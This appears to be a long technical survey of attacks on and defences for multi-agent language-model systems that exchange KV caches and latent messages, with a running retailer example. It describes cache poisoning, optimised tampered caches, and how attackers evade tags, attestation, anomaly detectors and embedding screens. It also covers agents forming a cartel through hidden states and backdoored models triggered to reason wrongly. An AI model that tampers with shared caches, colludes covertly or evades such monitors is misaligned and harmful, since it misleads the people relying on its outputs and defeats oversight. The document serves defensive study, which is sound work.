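The researchers optimised the added text on a local copy of the model, then measured how often later users got the wrong answer they had chosen. They tested three models of about 8 billion parameters on four sets of questions. When the store reused the cache unchanged, the attack succeeded 90 to 100 per cent of the time. Such stores often recompute some of the reused entries to improve accuracy. Recomputing a tenth of the reused entries still left success rates of 75 to 100 per cent, and in tests with Llama 3.1 8B, recomputing half lowered the average only to 39 per cent.

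Success depended heavily on the choice of text here too. In one comparison, 32 optimised tokens always worked, while 32 random tokens never did. A plain instruction to give the wrong answer worked 17.5 per cent of the time, and a longer passage of misinformation 23.5 per cent.

Reusing a cache in a new context distorts it considerably, even without an attacker. Zhang and colleagues found that reused keys typically differed by about 50 per cent from the ones the model would have computed in the new context, and reused values by about 25 per cent. Reuse without recomputation cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on HotPotQA from 73 to 58 per cent. Operators who accept that much distortion for speed may find it hard to notice a little more from an attacker.

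The near-perfect success rates probably overstate the danger. The main tests assumed that the attacker's version got into the store, but a popular document is likely to have an honest entry already, which the store would have to drop first. When Zhu and colleagues tried the same attack with a limited search budget on harder science and programming questions, it succeeded between 2 and 68 per cent of the time. The attack also weakens when the attacker has to prepare the text on a different model. Text that Zhang and colleagues optimised on Llama 3.1 8B changed Llama 3.3 70B's answer in about 75 per cent of cases, but produced the chosen wrong answer in only about 37 per cent. Llama 3.3 70B is the largest model in any of these experiments, and the result suggests that size alone isn't much protection.

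In Zhu and colleagues' attack on stored reasoning, the attacker needs only chat access. The attacker takes the model through a misleading argument, then has it write a harmless-looking passage. The system stores the passage's cache but not the argument. When a later user asked the same question, the attack succeeded between 40 and 79 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the task. The same passage was consistently less effective when the model computed its cache without the misleading argument, so some of the influence came from the cache rather than the words. A text detector flagged only 1 per cent of the stored passages.

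The success rate was between 16 and 46 per cent for different but related questions. The store in that test seems to have held only poisoned entries, while a real store would also return clean entries that dilute the poisoned ones. The models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters.

Hardware faults can also give a user the wrong cache. *BlockJack* (2026) describes a fault that changes the table recording where each request's cache is stored, so that a victim's request reads entries from the attacker's cache.

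### How long the poison lasts

A federated server can't easily subtract a poisoned update once other clients have trained on top of it, but the operator of a cache store can delete a poisoned entry. If the operator doesn't know which entry is bad, they can empty the whole store and let the model rebuild it from the original text, though this makes some answers slow.

A poisoned cache entry stays unchanged until the store drops or overwrites it, whereas in federated learning, later honest updates may gradually undo the poisoning. Many stores drop the entries that were requested least recently, so every victim who asks about a poisoned document helps keep its entry in the store.

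The influence can also last through a conversation. When Zhang and colleagues inserted unrelated text between the poisoned passage and the question, the attack still succeeded 55 per cent of the time on average after 1,024 tokens and 47 per cent after 2,048.

Stored reasoning could create a problem that is harder to fix. In the kind of system that Zhu and colleagues studied, users can save new reasoning that the model produced with the help of old caches. If one of those caches was bad, its influence might carry over to the new entry and remain after the original is deleted. The researchers kept the store's contents fixed during their tests, so it isn't known whether this happens.

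## Checking who sent a message and whether it was changed

The first defence to install is a check that each cache came from the agent named on it and wasn't altered in transit. This check adds little overhead and detects subtle changes as well as crude ones, whereas tests that look for unusual numbers are worse at catching subtle changes.

### Tagging each cache

The check relies on a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short digest. SHA-256, a standard hash function, produces a digest of 256 bits, and changing one bit of the data gives a completely different digest. A digest alone wouldn't stop an intruder, who could alter a cache and attach a new digest to match. A message authentication code (MAC) prevents this by mixing in a secret key that only the sender and receiver hold. In HMAC-SHA256, a widely used MAC, the tag for a message m is

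tag = H(K₂ ‖ H(K₁ ‖ m))

Here H is SHA-256, ‖ means joining end to end, and K₁ and K₂ are the secret key altered in two fixed ways. The receiver recomputes the tag from the message it received and compares the result with the tag that came with the message. An intruder without the key can do little better than guess the tag.

Brito and Baquero built a check of this kind for KV caches. The sender writes a manifest, a short record that describes the cache, and computes the tag over the manifest. Each field blocks a different trick:

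| Field in the manifest | What an intruder can no longer do |
|---|---|
| Sender | Pass off the web agent's cache as the contract agent's |
| Session | Resend a genuine cache from an earlier question |
| Model | Relabel a cache so that it goes through the wrong translator |
| Hash of the visible summary | Pair a harmless summary with a different cache |
| Tensor metadata, such as the shape | Make the receiver divide the same bytes into the wrong layers or tokens |
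| SHA-256 digest of the cache | Change any number in the cache |

The other fields are still needed alongside the digest. Suppose the credit agent sent a clean report on the supplier in March, before the missed payments, and an intruder kept a copy of the cache. If the intruder substitutes that copy in June, its digest, sender and model are all correct, and only the session is wrong.

In tests on a real tensor, the code accepted the original and rejected copies with one value changed, every value multiplied by eight, or every sign reversed. It also rejected the wrong session and the wrong key. Brito and Baquero then replayed records from their attack experiments, and the check accepted all 774 honest messages and rejected all 295 tampered ones. The earlier runs had saved only metadata about each cache, not the tensors, so the replay shows that the manifest logic works on realistic records.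 Only the smaller tests show that the code catches changed bytes. This limitation is not a serious worry, because SHA-256 is well understood and a failure would probably come from a programming mistake.

Brito and Baquero didn't report how long the check takes. If a processor core hashes one gigabyte per second, it would take roughly 0.28 seconds to hash the 279 megabytes that their system sends per question. Four specialists working in parallel would each need about 0.07 seconds, and the coordinator would need another 0.07 seconds to check the four caches in parallel. Together, these steps would take up about a fifth of the 0.63 seconds saved by sending caches instead of text.

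Each specialist needs its own key. If all four shared one, a compromised web agent could send caches in the credit agent's name. For the credit company, a digital signature is probably better than a MAC. The company signs with a private key that the retailer never sees, so the retailer could prove in a dispute that the company sent a particular cache.

The retailer has to check the credit agent's cache before translating it, because translation changes every number in it. But a check on arrival can't catch a later fault in the coordinator's own memory, such as the one *BlockJack* describes.

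### What a valid tag leaves open

Brito and Baquero point out that a compromised sender can sign its own malicious cache and produce a valid tag. The model field doesn't help, since the sender can write anything there.

Tags also don't protect against the poisoned stores that Zhang and colleagues studied, because the model itself computed those caches. A manifest could include a digest of all the text that came before the passage, so the coordinator could refuse a cache whose earlier text doesn't match its own. This would stop the attack, but it would also rule out reusing a passage's cache in new contexts, which is the reason such stores exist.

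To narrow the gap, the receiver needs evidence about how the sender computed the cache.

### Attesting the sender's hardware and model

Some processors and GPUs can run a program in a trusted execution environment, an isolated area that the machine's owner can't read or alter. Another party can use remote attestation to check which software was loaded there. The hardware hashes the software as it loads and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The other party then checks the signature and compares the hash with the one it expects.

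*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extended attestation to language models. The requester sends the inputs and a fresh random challenge, so that nobody can reuse an old report. A protected virtual machine on an Intel processor runs the model with an NVIDIA H100 GPU and hashes the inputs and outputs. The processor signs these hashes together with the GPU's own report. Attestation added less than 11 per cent to the running time of common operations.

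The system covers chat sessions and fine-tuning, among other things, but not KV caches. In principle, a sender could put a cache's digest in the same signed report. The retailer would then know which model file and program produced the credit agent's cache, and that nobody had edited the numbers before the program signed them.

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that the protected mode itself reduces throughput on recent hardware by about 1 to 3 per cent with careful configuration, and by 30 to 40 per cent with standard software. They work for a vendor, Confidential.ai, and they didn't measure attestation or transfers between machines. They also found that the encrypted link between a GPU and its host carries about 10 gigabytes per second. At that speed, a 279-megabyte cache takes about 0.03 seconds to leave the GPU,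 and the 3.5-gigabyte cache of a long document takes about 0.35 seconds. The older H100 doesn't encrypt its own memory or its links to other GPUs (*Confidential LLM Inference*, 2025), but its successors do.

The main weakness is physical access. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) used second-hand equipment to build a device for under $1,000 that sits between a server's processor and its memory. With it they extracted the attestation key from an Intel machine that Intel's own checks rated as fully trusted, which let them sign any report. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation with a report from a different computer while running the work without any protection. The attack works because the memory encryption always produces the same output for the same data at the same address. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), fixing this requires new hardware.

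Intel and AMD don't promise protection against such physical attacks, and *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes a similar exclusion in NVIDIA's threat model. Attackers don't always need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) demonstrates a software-only attack that extracts the root secret behind attestation on AMD's EPYC Milan processors.

This matters a lot for the retailer, because the peer it most wants to check may own the machine. If the credit company keeps its servers in its own office, an attestation report proves fairly little about a company determined to cheat. The report is stronger evidence if the company rents machines in a large cloud provider's guarded data centre. Chuang and colleagues note that, for this reason, some operators now verify a machine's location or accept only listed processors.

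Attestation also identifies the model without showing that it is good. If the credit company downloaded a tampered model, the report will correctly give the hash of the tampered file. Attestation helps the retailer only if it knows the hash of a vetted copy.

### Recomputing a sample of caches

A more direct check is to run the sender's model on the original text and compare the result with the cache that arrived. The retailer can do this for its three in-house specialists because it has both their documents and their model. Recomputing every cache would cancel the saving, so it might recompute a random share s. If n messages are tampered with, the chance of catching at least one is

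P = 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

If 5 per cent of messages are recomputed at random and an attacker tampers with 20, the chance of catching at least one tampered message is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. The chance is 5 per cent if the attacker tampers with only one message, and it takes 59 tampered messages to reach 95 per cent.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) applies similar reasoning to audits of large AI operators. If an operator falsifies one record in a thousand, checking 3,200 random records has a 96 per cent chance of exposing it, however many records there are. Sampling suits an auditor looking for systematic cheating, but someone who wants the retailer to sign one bad contract needs to tamper with only one cache. The retailer should therefore recompute every in-house cache that feeds into a contract or an order, and sample only the rest.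 It also has to pick the sample after the caches and their tags arrive, or a dishonest sender could behave well whenever it expected a check.

Checking a document's cache takes about as much computation as producing it, because both require a prefill. Text is faster to check than to write, because a checker can read the finished text in a single prefill, and *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that prefill handles three to five times as many tokens per second as writing. For the 32,768-token input that Heo and colleagues timed, one cache check would take almost seven seconds, so checking 5 per cent of messages would add about 0.35 seconds per message on average. The retailer could run routine checks after the coordinator has answered, but they would then expose a compromised specialist without preventing the first bad answer.

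Wordless reasoning makes recomputation harder. In Liu and colleagues' Vision Wormhole, a trained encoder compresses the sender's wordless steps into a message of fixed size. To recompute this message, a checker would need the sender's prompt, everything it had received from other agents, its model and its encoder. Small numerical differences may also accumulate over the wordless steps, whereas picking a word at each step would discard most of them. The sender could help by including the vectors it fed back into its model at each step. The checker could then process all the steps in one pass and test whether each one leads to the next.

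### Why honest results differ, and how much to allow

Two computers that correctly run the same model on the same text can still get slightly different caches, because they round after each addition and may add numbers in a different order. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives the same result. Adding the two 4s first and then adding their sum to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

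These differences are more predictable than they seem. Except with some compressed models, Cankaya got results identical to the last bit whenever the GPU type, software versions, weights, division of the model among GPUs, and batch size (the number of requests the GPU handles together) stayed the same. Of these, only the batch size normally changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one number per pass. Cankaya also reproduced the results of several GPU types exactly on an ordinary processor, so a checker may not need the sender's hardware. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) describes a method that avoids the rounding problem by using whole numbers, but the method doesn't yet support decoding from a stored cache.

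If the sender doesn't record these details, the checker has to accept small differences. In Cankaya's tests, just switching between versions of NVIDIA's software changed the hidden states by 1 to 5 per cent. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) shows how to set a tolerance. Once every 32 tokens, the sender records the 128 largest values of the final hidden state in a 258-byte fingerprint. The checker recomputes the state and counts how many of the 128 values differ in their exponent, the part of a stored number that sets its rough size.

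| Comparison | Values with a different exponent, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Same model and prompt, on different GPUs or attention software | At most 28 |
| Limit for acceptance | 38 |
| Prompt with a short added instruction to praise tacos | At least 67 |
| Different model | At least 125 |

The gap between honest and dishonest results is wide here, but Ong and colleagues warn that smaller changes to the prompt or the model are much harder to detect, and they didn't test compressed caches. Karvonen and colleagues use a different fingerprint. Both sides shorten the hidden state by multiplying it by the same random matrix, then measure the distance between the results. The checker uses honest runs on trusted machines to set the largest distance it will accept. Two tokens were enough to detect that a provider had compressed the model to 4 bits per weight, but detecting a cache compressed to 8 bits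 took up to 20 tokens with a noisier model.

Neither method is safe for latent messages as it stands. Both fingerprint the final hidden state, so a dishonest sender could compute an honest fingerprint and attach a different cache. The receiver should compare the cache itself, which it already has. This would very likely catch Brito and Baquero's optimised attack, which replaced whole reasoning entries. An attacker who knew the tolerance might still search for a harmful change within it, and neither paper tests this. Exact comparison, where possible, would rule out such changes.

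### When the receiver can't see the input

The credit agent's records are private, so the retailer can't recompute the agent's cache. A zero-knowledge proof seems to offer a way around this, since it can show that a computation was correct while keeping part of it secret. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a provider first publishes a commitment to its weights, which fixes them without revealing them. With each answer, the provider sends a proof that the committed weights produce that output from that input. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) proves small pieces of the computation separately and merges them into one proof, whose size doesn't grow with the model. *NanoZK* (2026) works layer by layer, which might suit caches, since they hold keys and values for every layer.

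Generating a proof takes too long. Karvonen and colleagues report that zkLLM, a system from 2024, took 986 seconds to prepare commitments and 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. A cache without wordless reasoning needs only one pass, so its proof would take minutes, compared with weeks for a long written answer. That is still far too long when caches save less than a second. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that needs less computation. The sender commits to every intermediate value, and the checker follows a random path from the output back to the input, testing whether each value follows from those before it. This method has a chance of catching an error but does not provide a full proof.

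Even a fast proof wouldn't settle the retailer's main question, which is whether the credit company altered the records before computing the cache. These proofs usually hide the model's weights but not the input. If a proof hid the records too, it would show only that the cache came from some set of records, and the credit company could have deleted the missed payments first. Karvonen and colleagues make a related point about fingerprints, which show that a text and its internal states match but not that the text is genuine.

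Planted instructions get past these measures for a similar reason. If the web agent correctly processes a hostile page, its cache will carry a valid tag, pass attestation and match the recomputed version.

### Signed, attested and proven updates in federated learning

Agents can use signatures in almost the same way as federated learning does. Signatures are easier to manage with four known peers than with thousands of phones, where one attacker may be able to register many devices, each with a valid key.

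Attestation and proofs need more development for federated learning because training is a longer computation than a prefill. Chantasantitam and colleagues can attest fine-tuning, so a client could show that it ran the agreed program on a dataset with a particular hash. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) develops zero-knowledge proofs of training for language models. In both settings, the evidence verifies the computation but not the accuracy of the data. A hospital that trains honestly on mislabelled scans can send a signed, attested and proven update that still harms the shared model.

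The retailer has an advantage over a federated server because it can recompute its in-house caches. A federated server can't repeat its clients' training because it never sees their data. Only the credit agent is in the same position as a federated client.

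## Screening each message for signs of tampering

A valid tag gives little assurance when the sender is dishonest, and the retailer can't recompute the credit agent's cache because it never sees the records. It can still use anomaly detection, which checks whether the numbers it receives look like those from an honest peer. A detector reduces each message to a score and compares the score with a threshold. It relies on an assumption about how tampered messages differ from honest ones, and it fails when an attacker can do harm with messages that don't differ in that way.

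### Three checks from federated learning

The simplest federated check is norm clipping. The norm of an update is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The server chooses a limit C, for instance the median length of recent updates, and shrinks any longer update to that length:

clipped Δ = Δ × min(1, C/‖Δ‖)

In the hospital example, a malicious client that sent +284 moved the predicted stay from 5 days to 100. If the server clipped updates to a limit of 3, it would count that update as +3, and the prediction would move only to 6.3 days. Clipping relies on harmful updates being large. It doesn't change an update's direction, so a client that sends +3 in every round keeps pushing the model the same way.

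A receiver could clip each key and value too, which would probably stop both crude attacks that Brito and Baquero tested. It would shrink entries that had grown eightfold back to roughly their original values, and random numbers of normal size did no harm in their experiments. Unlike rejection, clipping keeps the rest of the specialist's evidence. But a key of normal length can still take most of the attention, so clipping doesn't bound the specialist's influence as it does in averaging, where a limit of C prevents any client from moving the average of n updates by more than C/n.

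Clustering methods sort updates into groups with similar directions and keep the largest group, often only if it contains more than half of the clients. They assume that most clients are honest and that honest clients send similar updates. The retailer's specialists read different documents on purpose, so four honest caches may form four groups. The credit agent is the most likely outlier, even when it is honest, because its cache comes from a different model through an imperfect translator.

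FoolsGold, a method from 2018, treats similarity as the warning sign. It targets an attacker who registers many fake clients, which all push the model the same way, while honest clients with different data push in various directions. The server adds up each client's past updates and compares every pair of totals, a and b, by their cosine similarity:

cos = a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖)

The result is 1 when two totals point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. FoolsGold has no fixed cut-off, and the server gives a client less weight the more closely its total matches another client's. The assumption that honest peers differ suits the retailer well, but a single malicious specialist could go undetected because it has no accomplice whose total matches its own. Two honest specialists that read the same background document might also be mistaken for accomplices.

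### Comparing the size of keys

Brito and Baquero's own check compares each specialist with the others. For each question, it measures the size of the keys in every specialist's reasoning entries and divides by the median:

rᵢ = key size of specialist i / median key size of the specialists

If a ratio exceeds 1.25, the coordinator discards that specialist's cache and answers from the rest. It discards at most one cache per question, which assumes that only one specialist is malicious.

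The check caught the bad specialist on all 65 questions, both when random numbers replaced its reasoning entries and when the entries grew eightfold. It raised no false alarms on 253 honest caches. After the rejections, accuracy was 33.8 and 38.5 per cent respectively, compared with 32.3 per cent without an attack. However, the researchers chose the threshold after the fact, and with only 253 honest caches, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 1 per cent. The results are more reassuring on HotPotQA, where the check caught the bad specialist on all 7,405 questions under both attacks and for both model sizes, again with no reported false alarms.

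The ratio check caught none of the 65 caches that Brito and Baquero optimised to do harm, and none of 100 on HotPotQA, because these attacks kept the keys about the same size as those from honest peers.

Changes that the researchers had not optimised for the specific question also passed the size check every time, but any damage they did was too small to distinguish from chance. The check is therefore worth having against a careless or poorly equipped intruder, but it offers no protection against someone who can compute gradients through the coordinator.

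None of these tests used a translator, and a translator could make honest keys smaller. A regression that explains only part of the variation in the receiver's keys produces keys that vary less than the real ones. In the best pair that Heo and colleagues fitted, the regression explained 79 per cent of the variance, so the varying part of each key would be about 11 per cent too small (√0.79 ≈ 0.89). A dishonest credit agent could enlarge its keys by more than that before reaching a limit based on the in-house specialists. The retailer should set a separate limit for each sender, based on that sender's own honest messages.

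### Learned detectors, and how many alarms are true

Brito and Baquero looked for a better sign of tampering than key size. They let each candidate flag 5 per cent of honest caches, and at that rate the best simple statistic caught 35.4 per cent of the malicious ones. A trained classifier ranked caches by suspicion more accurately, but it still performed poorly at that false-alarm rate.

They also trained a detector to pick out the most suspicious specialist so that the coordinator could drop it. In a trial on 12 questions, the detector ranked the malicious specialist most suspicious 8 times. This fell to once when the attacker optimised against both the detector and the coordinator.

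The full test used 65 questions and compared the detector with a control that dropped the same number of specialists at random. The detector raised the number of correct answers from 8 to 11 against an attacker who ignored it. When the attacker took it into account, the detector rejected none of the 65 malicious caches and left 6 correct answers, compared with 7 for random dropping. The failure to reject any malicious caches is much stronger evidence against the detector than the one-answer difference, which doesn't show that it is worse than random dropping.

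Even without an adaptive attacker, most alarms from such a detector would be false. Suppose the retailer receives 10,000 messages and 1 per cent of them, or 100, are malicious. A detector with a recall of 0.354 catches about 35. At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, it also flags 495 of the 9,900 honest messages. Only 35 of the 530 alarms, or about 7 per cent, are true. In general, if π is the share of messages that are malicious, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate,

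share of alarms that are true = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

Perfect recall would raise the share of alarms that are true to only 17 per cent, because the false alarms come from the much larger honest group. For half of the alarms to be true at the original recall, the retailer would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.36 per cent.

If each question uses four caches and errors are independent, even a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would cause about 19 per cent of questions to lose at least one honest cache (1 − 0.95⁴).

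### Measuring every layer

Wang and colleagues report much better detection rates. They tested two detectors on their own attacks, which added a multiple α of a prepared direction d to a hidden state or a cache. They set both detectors' thresholds on clean runs, aiming for a false-alarm rate of about 5 per cent.

The projection detector assumes that the defender already knows the attack direction. It measures how far a state z lies from the clean average μ along that direction:

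s = |(z − μ)·d| / ‖d‖²

Adding αd to a state shifts the quantity inside the bars by exactly α, in units of ‖d‖², so a strong attack stands out.

The profile detector needs no knowledge of the direction. It records the length of the state at each layer in a list q, then compares the list with the median lengths m from clean runs:

s = ‖(q − m) / MAD‖

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance between a clean run's length and the median length at that layer. Dividing by it makes a small change count for more in layers where lengths in clean runs hardly vary. This detector works only if tampering changes the length of the state in at least one layer.

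The table gives the share of attacks each detector caught when the researchers used PCA directions and, for caches, changed both keys and values.

| Strength of the change (α) | Cache, direction known | Cache, direction unknown | Hidden states, direction known | Hidden states, direction unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on clean runs | 25.1% | 4.4% | 4.8% | 4.7% |
| 1 | 46.7% | 84.9% | 19.2% | 4.7% |
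| 2 | 66.9% | 94.4% | 56.0% | 5.1% |
| 4 | 97.6% | 100% | 85.3% | 11.6% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 48.4% |

For caches, the profile detector did better than the one with inside knowledge. The latter also produced five times as many false alarms as intended, so a threshold that suits one set of clean runs may not suit another. The most damaging cache changes that still gave well-formed answers had strengths of 4 or 5, and the profile detector caught all changes at those strengths. It was far less useful for hidden states. The change to the planner's hidden states that lowered accuracy by 18 points had a strength of 5, and the detector caught only 12 per cent of changes at strength 4 and 48 per cent at strength 8. The retailer would see only the cache that a peer computes from its hidden states, and these tests don't cover whether such a change would be detectable there.

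These results are compatible with Brito and Baquero's because Wang and colleagues' attacks didn't try to avoid detection. Suppose a state has length 10 and an attacker adds a change of length 4 at right angles to it. The new length is √(100 + 16), or about 10.8, and this 8 per cent rise is easy to notice if honest lengths vary by 1 per cent. An attacker who knew about the profile detector could keep the length at 10, which would leave the detector's score unchanged. Nobody has tested whether Wang and colleagues' directions remain as harmful under that restriction, but Brito and Baquero's optimised caches prove that changes of normal size can be harmful. The projection detector's weakness is that an attacker can choose a direction the defender hasn't seen.

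A watermark can reveal tampering without a definition of what an honest cache looks like. *KVMARK* (Beheshti and Xu, 2026) adds a faint pattern that depends on a secret key, and tampering disturbs the pattern. Its check recognised the pattern in all 1,500 genuine handoffs and never accepted a wrong key. But a compromised sender has its own key and can mark a malicious cache, so the watermark has much the same weakness as an authentication tag.

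### Learning what ordinary messages look like

Labelled examples of attacks soon go out of date, so some researchers train detectors only on ordinary messages. Kaur, Chari and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Transcript*, did this for agents that bid in a simulated auction. Some of the agents formed a cartel and used hidden states to coordinate low bids. For each of the m numbers recorded at a handoff, the detector uses the mean μⱼ and standard deviation σⱼ from ordinary messages about the same kind of task:

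S = (1/m) Σⱼ ((xⱼ − μⱼ)/σⱼ)²

The threshold is the score that 95 per cent of ordinary messages stay below. The formula treats the numbers as unrelated and averages over all of them, which can hide a large change in a few of them. If one number out of 1,000 moves from its mean to ten standard deviations away, S rises by only 0.1, while a typical ordinary message scores about 1.

The researchers measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1. The AUROC averaged 0.758 when sender and receiver were from the same model family and 0.628 when they were from different families and the message went through a translator. These figures understate how well the score detects strange latent messages, because some of the bad cases were cartels that coordinated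 in plain text and sent ordinary hidden states.

Performance improved greatly when Kaur and colleagues also checked how each message changed the receiver's bids, by comparing them with bids from a matching run in which they blocked the message or replaced it with a neutral one. Adding this check and a third score for unusual internal features raised average AUROC to 0.993 within a family and 0.854 across families. The comparison requires a fixed list of possible actions and a matching run for every suspect message. The cartel in this test used one fixed signal and didn't try to evade the monitor.

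The retailer could adapt the idea by checking whether the credit agent's cache makes the coordinator more willing to sign. It would have to allow for large effects from some honest caches, because a report of missed payments should change the recommendation.

*LATTE*, a detector from *When Collaboration Becomes a Trigger* (2026), uses only the direction of changes in an agent's hidden states. Just before the agent answers, LATTE compares its hidden states with those from the previous turn and scales each difference to length one, so matching the size of honest messages would not help an attacker. It then tests whether the differences lie close to the main directions of change in clean collaboration. LATTE assumes that harmful influence moves the agent in other directions, so an attacker who knew the main directions could try to stay within them.

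Harmful states aren't always unusual. *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (Parekh, 2026) studied models that an attacker had trained to reason wrongly whenever a trigger appeared in the input. This differs from tampering with a message, but it shows how much detection can depend on what the defender knows. On a model with 3 billion parameters, a classifier with labelled examples of triggered and clean runs separated them perfectly. A score based on distance from the centre, which used no knowledge of the trigger, had an AUROC of 0.001. It ranked the runs almost perfectly backwards because the triggered states lay closer to the centre than the clean ones, so a search for outliers would have flagged the clean runs. A defender could reverse the score, but only after learning that this attack makes states more typical.

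### Screening the text that travels with a cache

Each of the retailer's specialists also sends a one-line summary, which is much easier to inspect. Brito and Baquero tested a verifier that read these summaries and rejected suspicious specialists. When one specialist per question lied, the verifier rejected 33 of the 65 lying specialists and 89 of the 188 honest ones, which is barely better than chance. Accuracy fell from 23.1 to 20.0 per cent.

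More elaborate screens convert each text message into an embedding, here a single vector that a separate model computes for the whole message, and look for outliers. At ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, Zhang, Zheng and Chen (2026), in *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail*, showed why attackers can get past them. Suppose a detector accepts any message with a score of 0 or more and gives every honest message at least γ. Suppose also that the score changes by at most L per unit of distance between embeddings. A message within a distance of γ/L from an honest one then scores at least

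γ − L × (γ/L) = 0

and the detector must accept it. Training on obvious attacks can make this worse. When malicious messages lie far from honest ones, the detector can learn a wide margin γ, which enlarges the area where a subtler message is safe. Nothing in the argument depends on text, so it also applies to any score for caches that changes gradually.

The researchers tested the argument with three attacks that kept malicious messages close to ordinary ones. The most direct attack placed a short malicious part in an otherwise harmless message. The average distance between these messages and honest ones was 0.156, slightly less than the distance between honest messages that supported different answers (0.162). A screen strict enough to exclude the attack would therefore also exclude many honest messages that disagree with each other.

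On general-knowledge questions with Llama 3.1 8B, this attack reduced accuracy from 65.0 to 39.6 per cent. Two published screens, G-Safeguard and GUARDIAN, lowered it further, to 30.2 per cent. G-Safeguard did help against an obvious attack, raising accuracy from 21.4 to 42.4 per cent. It also helped on maths problems with Qwen3-4B, where it raised average accuracy under the three subtle attacks from 80.6 to 89.3 per cent.

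Zhang, Zheng and Chen propose using the sender's confidence as the signal instead. At each word, a language model assigns probabilities to the possible next words, and evenly spread probabilities indicate uncertainty. Withholding or discounting messages with many uncertain words raised Llama's average accuracy under the subtle attacks from 38.8 to 52.7 per cent on the general-knowledge questions. The signal becomes less reliable as agents repeat each other's claims. Without early filtering, its score for identifying the malicious agent fell from 0.83 in the first round to 0.55 in the third, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

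This is hard to apply to the credit agent because wordless reasoning produces no sequence of chosen words to score, and the retailer would have to trust the probabilities the company reports for its own model. The tests also didn't include an attacker who tried to appear confident.

### Reading a latent message

If the retailer could translate a cache back into words, an auditor could inspect it like any other message. The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that predicts one property from a model's internal numbers. *What Do Latent Agents Actually Represent?* reports that probes could identify the task and the agent's role almost perfectly from hidden states in a four-agent system. Messages in *HyLaT* (2026), which mixes text with latent communication, also form visible groups by subject.

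A probe of this kind might detect that someone had replaced a report on a supplier with a cache about medicine. It would be much less likely to detect that someone had removed the missed payments from the report. *LatentLens* (2026), which probes hidden states for a question's subject area, cautions that such results don't measure how much other information the states contain or how useful it is. *What Do Latent Agents Actually Represent?* also found a signal of whether the answer would be correct, strongest in the middle layers. This signal was equally strong in single agents, so it may help predict mistakes but isn't specific to communication or tampering.

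An activation oracle can answer a wider range of questions. It is a language model trained to describe another model's hidden states (*Activation Oracles*, 2025). The auditor writes a question with placeholder tokens, and the system adds the hidden states to the oracle's own states at those positions. The retailer could ask, "Does this report mention missed payments?" An activation oracle would suit systems that send hidden states, such as Interlat, better than those that send keys and values.

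An activation oracle's answers aren't reliable enough to clear a suspicious message. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what a hidden state represents from what an oracle can put into words, and studies oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. An oracle might therefore fail to mention something that strongly affects the receiver. Asking the oracle how sure it is doesn't help much, since *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) finds that stated confidence barely predicts whether an answer is right. Sampling several answers and keeping only those that agree works better.

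An auditor also shouldn't assume that a message is safe because each vector looks harmless when read on its own. When Parekh decoded the individual reasoning steps of a small model under attack, every step pointed to the correct answer, yet the model's final answer was always wrong. The harmful information lay in how the steps related to one another. The attacker had retrained that model, so an honest receiver might not respond in the same way.

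*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) describes an audit that doesn't require decoding the message. The auditor replaces the message with one of similar length from another example, keeps the receiver's prompt, model and settings the same, and observes how the answer changes. If the retailer did this with the credit agent's cache after a bad recommendation, it could learn whether the cache had caused the recommendation. It would still need the company's records to find out whether the cache was false.

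## Combining messages from several peers

A receiver with several peers can combine all their messages by a rule that limits how far a few bad ones can move the result, without working out which peers are lying. Federated learning researchers have studied this approach, called robust aggregation, since at least 2017. The rules work best when honest peers send similar messages. The retailer's specialists send different ones by design, so the rules may remove the evidence that the coordinator most needs.

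### Five rules

Suppose n peers each send a vector and up to f of them are Byzantine. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that no weighted average can withstand even one. If peer i sends Vᵢ and has a fixed weight λᵢ, an attacker in position n can turn the result into any vector U by sending

(U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / λₙ

The malicious +284 in the hospital example came from this formula. A safer rule has to treat messages differently depending on where they lie.

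The **coordinate-wise median** handles each coordinate separately and keeps the middle value, or the mean of the middle two when n is even. The **trimmed mean** drops at least the f largest and f smallest values in each coordinate and averages the rest. If fewer than half of the peers are bad, both rules keep every coordinate within the range of the honest values. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, proved a stronger result for clients whose data all come from the same source. On well-behaved problems, the error of the trained model is roughly proportional to

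α/√s + 1/√(sn)

where α is the share of bad clients and s is the number of examples each client holds. The median also needs s to be large compared with n. Adding clients shrinks the second term but not the first, so a bad minority always costs some accuracy. No other rule can do better than this, apart from constants. Yin and colleagues also point out that resisting attack isn't enough, since a server that ignored every message and always output zero would be perfectly robust and completely useless.

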